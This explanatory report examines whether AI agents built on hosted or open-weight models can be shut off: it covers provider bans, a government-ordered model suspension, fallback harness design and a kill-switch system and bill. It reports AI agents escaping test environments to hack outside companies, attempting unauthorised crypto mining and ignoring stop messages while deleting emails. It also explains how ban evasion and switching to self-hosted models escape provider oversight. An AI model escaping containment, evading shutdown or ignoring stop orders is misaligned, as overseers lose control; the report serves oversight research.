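# Open-weight models and AI agents that no provider can shut off

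## What does an AI agent need in order to run, and who controls each part?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose actions, carries them out, and repeats this until it reaches a goal. Most current agents rely on large language models, which take in and produce text. Agents write software, search the web, answer messages and make purchases, and some run around the clock with little human attention.

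Developers, the organisations that train models, make them available in two main ways. A developer may keep a model on its own computers and let customers use it over the internet through an application programming interface (API). This is called a hosted model, and if the public can reach a model only in this way, it is a closed model. A developer may instead publish the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with enough computing power can then download and run this open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls most of them "open-weight" instead, because the release does not include the training data or the training pipeline.

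A company that hosts a model can refuse to serve a customer whose agent causes harm, and the agent then loses the model that chooses its actions. No company can withdraw the model this way if the agent uses a copy of the weights on a private machine. How much this difference matters depends on what else the agent needs and who can take it away.

### One step of an email agent

For example, a small firm might use an agent that answers customers' email and pays the monthly bill for the server it runs on. A customer might write to ask for a copy of an invoice.

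This message is handled by the harness, the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and a loop. Some engineers say "scaffold", usually for the parts that they assemble before the model runs, though *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds that the two blur in practice. A timer may start the harness. OpenClaw, an open-source harness, starts a turn every thirty minutes by default. The harness finds the new message and sends the model a block of text containing the agent's standing instructions, its notes from earlier work, the customer's email and a description of each available tool.

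The next step is inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Here the output is a structured request that names a tool, such as one that searches the invoice folder, and supplies the customer's name. *How tool use works*, a technical guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the arrangement as a contract in which the model emits a request, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The harness, not the model, performs the search, adds the result to the text and sends everything to the model again. The second output names the tool for sending email, and the harness logs in to the firm's mailbox and sends the invoice. When an output contains no tool request, the loop ends and the harness saves a note of what happened. Paying for the server works the same way, with a payment tool in place of the email tool.

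The agent needs the saved note because a model retains nothing from one request to the next. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents acquire skills, attributes capability to the model, and reliability and memory to the loop around it. Next week, the agent will have information about this customer only if the harness reads it from a file and sends it to the model again.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, writes the same structure as a pair:

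$$\mathcal{A} = \langle \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{H} \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $\mathcal{H}$ is the harness, which the survey divides into six components: an interface for observations, a manager for the model's input text, the control loop, an interface for actions, a store for state, and a layer for checks and permissions. $\mathcal{M}$ may contain several models, and the harness then also has to choose which one acts at each step. In this description, the model is a component that an owner can replace, although the agent may then perform better or worse.

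### The parts and who can withdraw them

The email agent needs weights, inference, a harness, stored state, a machine, accounts and money. Different parties control these, and the effects of losing each one can differ.

The developer of a closed model keeps the *weights*, and the agent's owner never holds a copy. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model remains usable whatever the developer later decides. According to Tse and colleagues, a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again.

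Whoever runs the model controls *inference*. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching public access to a model's capability, lists what a developer can do while it hosts the model itself: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. A provider can revoke access for one account, a group of users or everyone. An agent that loses access can lose tools as well as the model, because some providers also run tools. Anthropic, for example, runs web search and code execution on its own servers for customers who want them.

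The *harness* is ordinary software, and nobody can easily take an installed copy of an open-source harness away from its user. The agent's *stored state* is a set of files, which anyone with control of the disk can erase. Someone can also trick the agent into erasing them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to break them. One researcher adopted the display name of an agent's owner, opened a new private channel and told the agent to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, which it did. A backup would have limited the damage, because an owner with copies of the state and the harness can start the agent again somewhere else. An agent is therefore different from an instance, which is one running copy of it. A persistent agent is one that runs for days or longer, keeps its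 state and restarts after interruption.

The harness also needs a *machine* that stays on. Shapira and colleagues gave each agent its own virtual machine at Fly.io, a cloud company, with 20 gigabytes of permanent storage. A cloud company can switch such a machine off. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes agents that might pay their own running costs, points out that having money does not help the instance that was running there. A modest server is enough if the model runs elsewhere, but running the weights as well takes much more hardware.

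*Accounts* let the agent act on the outside world. If the email company closes its mailbox, the agent keeps running but can no longer answer email. It may have trouble getting a new mailbox on its own. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* needed significant human help to set up their ProtonMail mailboxes.

*Money* pays for most of the rest, including inference, outside tools, cloud machines, transaction fees and failed attempts. If the email agent pays by card, its bank can block the payments. If it holds cryptocurrency, whoever has the cryptographic key controls the wallet, and no company can disable the wallet itself. But the companies behind stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value tracks an ordinary currency, can freeze them, as Hu and Fangting (2026) point out in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a speculative design paper about agents that outlive their owners. An agent that runs out of money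 keeps running until the server's paid period ends, and anyone who tops up the account can bring it back if its state survives.

The owner can usually access all of these parts. Shapira and colleagues define the owner as the human operator who first configures the agent, has administrative control over its environment and can change or revoke its permissions. They define the provider as the organisation that supplies the model.

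### Three grades of dependence

Open weights mainly change who can supply inference. An agent can get inference in three ways, which differ in how much the agent depends on a model provider.

- *The developer's own API.* The company that trained the model also runs it, and every request passes through its systems.
- *An inference host.* A company other than the developer runs open weights and sells the output. Several hosts may offer the same model. A model router, a service that passes each request to one of many hosts or developers, can make it easier to switch between them.
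- *Self-hosting.* The agent's owner runs the weights on hardware that the owner has bought or rented. This requires a runtime, the software that loads the weights and answers requests on a given machine.

An open licence does not by itself move an agent from one grade to another. Four of the six agents in *Agents of Chaos* used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. One of them, Quinn, accessed it through Moonshot's own API. When researchers asked Quinn about the prison sentence of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, or about research into censorship by language models, the replies broke off partway with the message "An unknown error occurred". The message included no reason, so the researchers' conclusion that the provider was interfering rests on the pattern of topics. Either way, Quinn depended on Moonshot because its harness sent requests to the developer's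 servers, even though anyone could download the weights. Running the same weights on another machine would have protected Quinn from interruptions at Moonshot's API, but would not have removed any refusals that Moonshot had trained into the weights.

The table applies the three grades to the email agent, assuming its harness runs on a rented server unless the owner hosts everything.

| Who could stop it? | Developer's own API | Inference host | Self-hosting |
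|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Yes, unless the owner switches to another model | Not directly | No |
| Inference host | Has no role | Yes, unless the owner switches to another host | Has no role |
| Company that rents out the machine | Yes | Yes | Yes on rented hardware; no on the owner's own |
| Email company | Can end the email work, not the program | Can end the email work, not the program | Can end the email work, not the program |
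| Bank, card company or stablecoin issuer | Yes, once bills go unpaid | Yes, once bills go unpaid | Only if the agent has bills that it must pay to keep running |
| Owner | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Downloaded weights remove the model provider as a shut-off point but leave the others in place. The provider is fully removed only if the agent's owner self-hosts the model. An agent that uses an inference host still has a provider, though its owner may find that provider easier to replace.

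An owner who self-hosts a model takes on the work that the provider used to do. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models demand substantial computing power and technical expertise. Bankless, a cryptocurrency news outlet, considers running models locally unrealistic for most hobbyists who build agents. An owner who rents the hardware depends more heavily on the cloud company, which now supplies the machines for both the model and the harness. A single company may therefore still be able to stop a self-hosted agent that has no model provider.

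### No provider, no owner, misaligned

Accounts of agents that nobody can switch off often merge three separate properties. An agent has no provider when its weights are self-hosted. It has no owner when no person or organisation directs it or answers for it. The third property is misalignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, so a misaligned agent acts in ways that neither its developer nor its owner intended. An agent that sends fraudulent email because its owner told it to is a case of misuse, not misalignment, and may be following its instructions perfectly.

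An agent can have any one of these properties without the other two. For example, a medical clinic might run its email agent on its own hardware so that patient data never leaves the building. That agent has no provider, but it has an owner and may do exactly what the clinic wants. Tse and colleagues list such local deployment as a benefit of open weights.

*What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a hypothetical example of an agent without an owner. An engineer builds "Agent A" on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instructs it to take freelance programming jobs, gives it $50 and walks away. Nobody directs Agent A any longer, but it still does the work its creator intended, and Anthropic can cut it off as long as it relies on Anthropic's hosted models. An agent may also lose its owner by accident. *Law at the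 Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal infrastructure for AI, distinguishes agents designed to have no accountable principal from those that have outlived their human principal or become detached from them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that a useful AI, perhaps one that supervises other AIs, could keep working normally for a long time without human oversight. If it then caused harm, people looking for a responsible owner might not find one.

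Agents have shown misalignment even when both an owner and a provider were present. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) covers a paper in which a research team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reported that an agent had attempted unauthorised cryptocurrency mining during training. In a larger case, agents that OpenAI was testing exploited vulnerabilities in the company's internal test environment, reached the internet and entered the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human's knowledge or approval. The newsletter Hyperdimensional calls these agents "rogue" but not "sovereign", because their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, where staff could have cut the power. The agents did not try to copy their own weights out of OpenAI's systems, which is known as self-exfiltration.

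Each property calls for a different response. Agent A has no owner who could receive a court order, but a provider can stop it by revoking its access. A court can order the clinic to stop its agent, which no provider can cut off. Better training might have prevented the mining attempt, but it wouldn't settle who is liable for an abandoned agent.

In practice one property may make another more likely. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety training, and anyone who holds the weights can do such training without a provider's knowledge. Hu and Fangting expect an agent without an owner to drift from its original purpose because nobody remains to notice or correct errors, though their paper is a design fiction and offers this mainly as a scenario. Tse and colleagues, however, leave loss of control off their list of risks that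 open release amplifies or alters, although it is among the "red lines" they adopt for unacceptable outcomes. They leave it off because they see no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes it worse than proprietary release does. This is a judgement about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already possible with existing models and tools. It deserves some caution because Z.AI, which co-developed their framework, publishes open models itself. Tse and colleagues intend to add loss of control to the list if future evidence shows that open release amplifies it.

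## How do companies that host AI models cut off abusive users?

A company that hosts a model can cut off a user at any moment, but first it has to notice the abuse. Every request passes through the company's own computers, so it can check them for signs of misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* credits this arrangement for some of Anthropic's recent discoveries of misuse.

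### What the provider can see

Providers check the text of requests with classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise particular kinds of dangerous request and can block an exchange or alert staff to an account. Some users describe their own wrongdoing in their requests. According to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Russian operatives whom OpenAI banned had used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors about their work.

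Providers also have information about the account, such as the payment card, the email address and the network addresses the user connects from. An account may look ordinary until someone compares it with others. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes one account that logged in through proxies, which are servers that pass on traffic and so hide where it comes from. A group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned had used the same proxies.

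Some abuse is hard to detect even with all this information. A user who was buying goods for Russian government and defence customers asked Claude for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, and Anthropic found each request mundane on its own. Other users reach a model through services with zero data retention, which means nobody stores the text of their requests and investigators cannot read it later.

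### From a warning to a ban

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators first review suspicious activity, then identify who is behind it if the evidence allows, ban the accounts, improve the classifiers and share what they have learned. The first warning may come from outside the company. OpenAI's investigation of a group based in Cambodia, described in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), began with a lead from WhatsApp.

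Companies can put this much work into only some bans. Anthropic based one study of cyber misuse on 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators had found, and that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It bans many more accounts overall. Banned users sent Anthropic about 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025, and the company overturned about 1,700 bans.

A provider can also take milder steps than a ban. The model may refuse a request, or a classifier may block it, while the account stays open. The provider can limit how many requests an account sends, or revoke a single API key, the secret code that identifies a program to the provider. It can also ask for proof of identity, as Anthropic does when it sees signs that someone is reselling access or connecting from a country it does not serve. Anthropic bans accounts that fail this check.

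After a ban, the provider may warn the victims and pass information to the authorities or to other companies. OpenAI gave the relevant authorities its findings about the Russian accounts and a separate Iranian group, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

### How much happens before the ban

iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* points out that Google disables accounts after it detects misuse, not in real time, so attackers can get something out of the model first. How much they get varies widely in the cases that providers have published.

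The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and gave it small tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of the sustained activity.

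Anthropic banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them, so some probably stayed active during the investigation. It has not published the number of accounts or the date of the first misuse. MITRE, an organisation that catalogues known attacks, places the campaign in September 2025. That would mean it lasted a few weeks at most, although the date may only reflect when Anthropic noticed it. The bans could not undo the break-ins. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to victims' networks to other teams, who would not necessarily need Claude to use that access.

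Anthropic's 2026 report includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* dates the report to 10 September. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and most of the work could also serve medicine. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in regions that Anthropic does not serve. That month they banned all the accounts they could link to the platform. Anthropic does not say how long it had been running.

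In the other biology cases, users got further before anyone stopped them. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. Classifiers on the stronger models pushed the researcher onto Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic judges gave only limited help. In another case, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour.

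In the last two cases, which concerned venoms and toxins, the classifier let most of the work through because it is meant to keep novices away from known biological weapons. Anthropic banned both accounts in May 2026, but for breaking its regional rules. A researcher doing the same work from a supported country might have been harder to ban.

OpenAI's latest threat report, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian group and an Iranian group. The Russian group ran a fake think tank in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The Iranian operation may therefore have lasted about fifteen months, though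 these dates do not show when it started using ChatGPT. OpenAI did not say how many accounts it banned.

By the time of the bans, politicians in several countries had probably responded to the Russian group's fabrications. OpenAI rated the operation's impact five on a six-point scale, higher than any other it had disrupted. But WXXI News reports that AI-generated material was a minority of the group's work. The group may have lost little more than a convenient way to write reports when it lost access to ChatGPT.

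Google caught one abuser much earlier. PROMPTFLUX is malware that called Gemini, Google's model, while running to get new code that antivirus software would not recognise. One version was meant to rewrite itself every hour. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) says Google identified the malware in early June 2025, while it was still in testing and could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. Its developer had disabled the function that would replace its code. Google disabled the "assets" associated with the malware but did not say how many accounts these included or how long they had been active.

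These cases give a rough idea of what a provider can miss, but not of how quickly providers usually act. Companies choose which cases to publish, and they can't publish abuse they never found.

### How well do bans hold?

A banned user may simply open another account. The operator of the virology platform was back within days. Within weeks, the operator was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, and the platform's users were still reaching Claude through partner services that stored no data.

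The largest figures for *new accounts* come from disputes over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. It made further accusations in September. The table gives Anthropic's figures, counting each request and Claude's answer as one exchange.

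| Accused developer | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | Before 23 February 2026 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main groups | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 273 | About 770,000 | 10 days in June 2026 |
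| Moonshot, relaying its own customers' requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days |

These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors. TechInformed reported that none of the three developers accused in February had responded publicly by publication. If the February figures are right, each account handled fewer than 700 exchanges on average, so losing one would have mattered little. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to an organisation and act against them together.

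An agent's owner may not know which company can cut the agent off. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's customers believed its Kimi model was answering them when their requests were going to Claude. A ban by Anthropic could therefore have cut off an agent that paid for Kimi, even though the agent's owner had no contract with Anthropic.

*Stolen API keys* let an attacker use a model without opening an account. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and related organisations for a month using only stolen keys, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. An attacker linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, used one stolen key for about three weeks. Anthropic says all these keys came from its customers' systems, not its own. Stolen keys are hard to spot because the requests appear to come from the rightful owner, who may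 also have to pay for them. Revoking a key stops the thief from using it, but also interrupts any legitimate software that depends on it.

*Resellers* obtain access to AI models in bulk, often through false identities or stolen keys, and sell it on. A studio in China used resellers to run more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, the apps used Claude to chat with at least 25,000 users under more than 4,700 fake identities. Banning one account does little to stop a customer like this, because the reseller can replace it. Resellers may also cheat their customers. One sold access to another model as "Claude" and stole its customers' login details.

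*Moving to another provider* may be easier still. After the bans, the virology platform's developer rerouted its biology requests to models with weaker safeguards. According to Anthropic, Zhipu stopped trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because it considered their safeguards weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other video models.

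Providers can make such moves harder by warning each other, as Anthropic did in the virology and dating cases. A warning helps only if another company controls access to the next model. PROMPTSTEAL, malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group attributes to the Russian hacking group APT28, used an open-weight model through Hugging Face, so Google had no account or key to disable. Other users may have no provider. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) cites an earlier finding that China's covert online operations emphasise open-weight models running on local machines.

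Bans can still help when the user comes back, because returning takes time and money and the user may only be able to use weaker models. Published reports also contain little about people who give up after a ban, so they probably make bans look less effective than they are.

### What a ban does to an unattended agent

The people in these cases could look for another way to get access, but an unattended agent may not be able to. When the provider rejects its key, the harness receives an error instead of the model's next instruction. Unless someone has programmed an alternative, the harness can only try again or stop. The agent can't plan how to get a new account because it has lost access to the model that did its planning.

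PROMPTFLUX would have been especially easy to cut off. Its author had written one API key into the program and instructed Gemini to keep that key when rewriting the code. If Google had revoked the key, every copy using it would have lost access to Gemini at once. The author had, however, prepared for Google to withdraw a particular model by having the program request the latest stable version of Gemini Flash instead of a fixed one.

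More capable operations also leave agents to work unattended. A Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic banned had thirteen agents collecting documents on a schedule, including material from American military websites. Without a model, such agents could not decide what to do next, but any ordinary programs they had started could keep running. The Russian espionage group in the same report had scheduled jobs that automatically renewed stolen logins and copied victims' files. If those jobs did not call Claude, banning the group's accounts would not have stopped them.

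A ban also leaves the agent's saved state intact, so an owner who returns with a new key can restart it, perhaps within minutes. If nobody returns, the agent stays inactive.

An owner can prepare for a ban by giving the harness several keys or a second provider. The hacktivist's software already switched between stolen keys automatically, and a system like that needs no human attention until the last key fails. To stop such an agent, providers would have to find and revoke all its keys, possibly at several companies.

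An agent might also make these preparations itself while it still has a model. It would need to get through sign-up, payment and perhaps an identity check, and it might need a person's help, as the agents in *Agents of Chaos* did with their mailboxes. Software sometimes passes these checks. Anthropic describes a criminal's bots that passed automated identity checks at online exchanges and marketplaces and stored the verified accounts for later use, though a person had built and directed the bots. No agent in the cases above opened a new model account on its own initiative, before or after a ban.

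## Does withdrawing a model stop the agents that use it?

If an agent has no other model to use, withdrawing its model stops it from choosing new actions, but its program may keep running. The email agent described earlier runs its harness on a rented server and gets its model from a provider. Four acts could interrupt this agent.

| Act | Who can do it | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
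| Banning the account | The provider | All model output for that account | The harness, and the model for every other customer |
| Withdrawing the model | The provider, by choice or under a government order | All output from that model, for every customer | Every customer's harness, and the provider's other models |
| Refusing output to one job | Whoever runs the model, if requests carry a job label | Output for that job | The job's own program, and the account's other jobs |
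| Ending the agent's process | Whoever controls the machine | The harness | The model, the account, and any timer that can start the agent again |

A model provider can do the first three. It can't end the agent's process unless it also runs the harness.

Ending the process may not stop the agent permanently either. Advice for administrators on the website of ServiceNow, which sells office automation software, includes switching off the agent's trigger as well, because otherwise the agent could restart while staff investigate.

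Telling an agent to stop is less reliable than any of these acts, because it works only if the model complies. According to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, Meta's AI safety director sent her OpenClaw agent three messages from her phone telling it to stop deleting her emails. The agent deleted 200 emails, and she had to run to her computer to end the program.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

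In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from all users at once. It had released them on 9 June as two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (2026), from the unofficial newsletter Claude Marketplaces, cites an Axios report that the directive came in a letter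 from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The directive did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. Anthropic's status page showed a suspension notice from 00:50 UTC on 13 June, according to tokenmixai in *I Checked Why Claude Fable 5 Was Suspended 4 Days After Launch*. That was about three and a half hours after the directive arrived. Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", so a provider can evidently withdraw a model this widely deployed in one evening.

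The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complied with the directive but disagreed with it. In its own tests, every model it tried could produce the same exploit code, including its small Haiku 4.5 model and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this finding. If the finding is right, the directive did not stop attackers from getting this code, because they could use another model.

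Access returned in stages:

- On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.
- On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed the change publicly.
- On 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services. Anthropic said that it would restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

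Fable returned to its users after nearly three weeks with a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so an agent that worked smoothly before the suspension might encounter new refusals after it.

### What happened to work that was already running

Anthropic apologised for the disruption but did not say in either of its statements what happened to jobs in progress. According to Claude Marketplaces, new sessions fell back to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Programs that requested Fable by name through the API received errors. Someone who opened a new session could therefore keep working with a different model. Whether an agent could do the same depended on how its owner had set up the harness.

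Customers who reached Fable through a model router lost it too. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* announced that the company had suspended the model for all users to comply with the directive, but Anthropic's other models remained available. LLM Gateway, another router, attributed the suspension to a "usage-policy matter" with Anthropic in *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* and did not mention the government. Its customers received a message that the model had been deactivated, and its software stopped choosing Fable as a substitute for other models.

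Many programs wait and try again after an error, which helps when a server is briefly overloaded but not when the provider has suspended the model. Example code from tokenmixai, who works for a model router, makes five attempts and doubles the pause after each failure, starting from one second. An agent with this code would give up after about half a minute.

If a timer starts the agent every thirty minutes, as OpenClaw's does by default, the agent would keep trying. It could fail hundreds of times before 1 July, then succeed and continue from its saved notes. The suspension would only have paused this agent, and nobody would have had to restart it.

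Owners of long-running agents also have to plan for routine withdrawals. Anthropic was due to retire the older models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 15 June, three days after the directive. Claude Marketplaces warned that requests for either would return errors, with no automatic replacement.

### Switching to a fallback model

Spare keys do not help an agent when the provider withdraws the model itself, but a second model does. The sample code from tokenmixai suggests how such a harness would handle the suspension:

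1. The harness requests output from Fable and receives an error.
2. It checks the type of error. If the server is busy or has failed, it tries Fable again. If the provider has suspended the model, it does not.
3. It sends the request to another model, such as Opus 4.8.
4. It records which model the owner wanted and which one answered.

The second model can take over mid-task because the harness sends it the same instructions, notes and tool descriptions that it would have sent to Fable. However, the second model may make mistakes that Fable would have avoided. The harness might also have to shorten a long task history if the second model accepts less text than Fable, which accepts up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

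A harness has to handle a refusal differently from a withdrawal. When Fable's safeguards block a request, the API returns a successful response labeled as a refusal, so a harness that looks only for errors would miss it. According to an Anthropic help page, the company can also switch models itself, and by default it re-runs a blocked Fable request on an Opus model in the same conversation.

In June, Vercel, LLM Gateway and tokenmixai suggested only hosted models as replacements, mostly from Anthropic, with GPT-5.5 and Gemini as alternatives. An open-weight model can also replace the withdrawn one, because the harness needs only a model name and an address for its requests. The address may belong to an inference host or to a runtime on the owner's machine.

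For example, the email agent's owner might have listed Fable first and a small open-weight model on an office computer second. When Anthropic suspended Fable, the agent would have switched to the second model and kept answering customers, perhaps less well. The withdrawal would have moved the agent from a model that its provider could monitor and shut off to one that no provider could monitor or shut off. None of the June notices describes an agent that did this, but the switch requires no unusual software.

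Even if an agent can fall back on another model, withdrawal can reduce the danger when it comes from an ability that only the withdrawn model has. A hacking agent that relied on Mythos 5 might accomplish much less with a weaker model. But if the danger comes from the agent's instructions, any model that can follow them and does not refuse can replace the withdrawn one. An agent that sends fraudulent invoices does not need the best model available. A misaligned model might also leave harmful plans in the agent's notes, which its replacement could read and follow.

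### Stopping one job at OpenAI

An agent can do harm far from the computer that runs its model. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Their weights apparently stayed on OpenAI's computers. The evidence for this is Hyperdimensional's account and *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The OECD entry is weak support because an AI system wrote its summary.

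The agents could reach other companies' systems by sending commands, without copying their weights there. OpenAI could therefore have stopped them from choosing further actions by cutting off the model's output. As with a ban, this would not have undone the break-ins or stopped any ordinary programs left running. After the incident, OpenAI warned that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. If agents like these ran on downloaded weights, the people trying to stop them might first have to find the machines running them.

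Owning the computers a model runs on does not guarantee that a company can stop it quickly. In September, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the internet restrictions on its training environment and used it to reach an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the training run did not stop automatically. This caused confusion about whether it should have stopped, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

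On 9 November OpenAI announced a system for stopping such runs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research job that uses a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

A job is a program that a researcher starts, such as an experiment or an evaluation. It registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case and gives it an identifier. The job includes this identifier in every request to an inference engine, the system that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room before producing any output, and refuses the request if a person or a monitoring system has told Control Room to stop the job.

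OpenAI put the check in the inference engine so that stopping a job would not depend on the job's own code. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI's research code is decentralised and changes often, while a smaller and more uniform set of programs handles inference. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*.

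The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which stores recent permissions so that the system can handle a large volume of requests. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. The delay is measured from when Control Room receives the instruction to stop, so it excludes the time a monitor takes to notice a problem and the time staff take to decide what to do. Control Room could have shortened the September delay if the monitor had stopped the run automatically, but a reviewer who is unsure whether to stop a job could still take hours.

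The job's own program keeps running after a stop. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes a sequence in which the program can keep requesting output and the engine rejects each request. The program could also finish a command the model had already chosen, such as copying a set of files. If it had a route to the internet like the one in September, it could in principle send its requests to another company's model, which Control Room does not check.

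Control Room covers OpenAI's research, not its customers' agents. Raj says OpenAI has separate tools for taking down the models it serves to the public. Control Room also depends on OpenAI running every inference engine the jobs use. Someone who downloads an open-weight model chooses their own runtime, which can work without anyone's permission. They would be free to add or remove a check like Control Room's.

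### What a legal duty to keep an off switch would cover

On 23 July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. The bill has no legal force unless Congress passes it.

The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. The duty would apply to a company only if it operates such a system, or a product that includes one, and offers the system to others through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

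These companies would have to be able to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system or disabling one of its capabilities. Another option is to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. In that case, an agent might keep running by design, but on a model that the government considered safer.

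The Secretary could also order a company to act after certain serious incidents. These include loss of control, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

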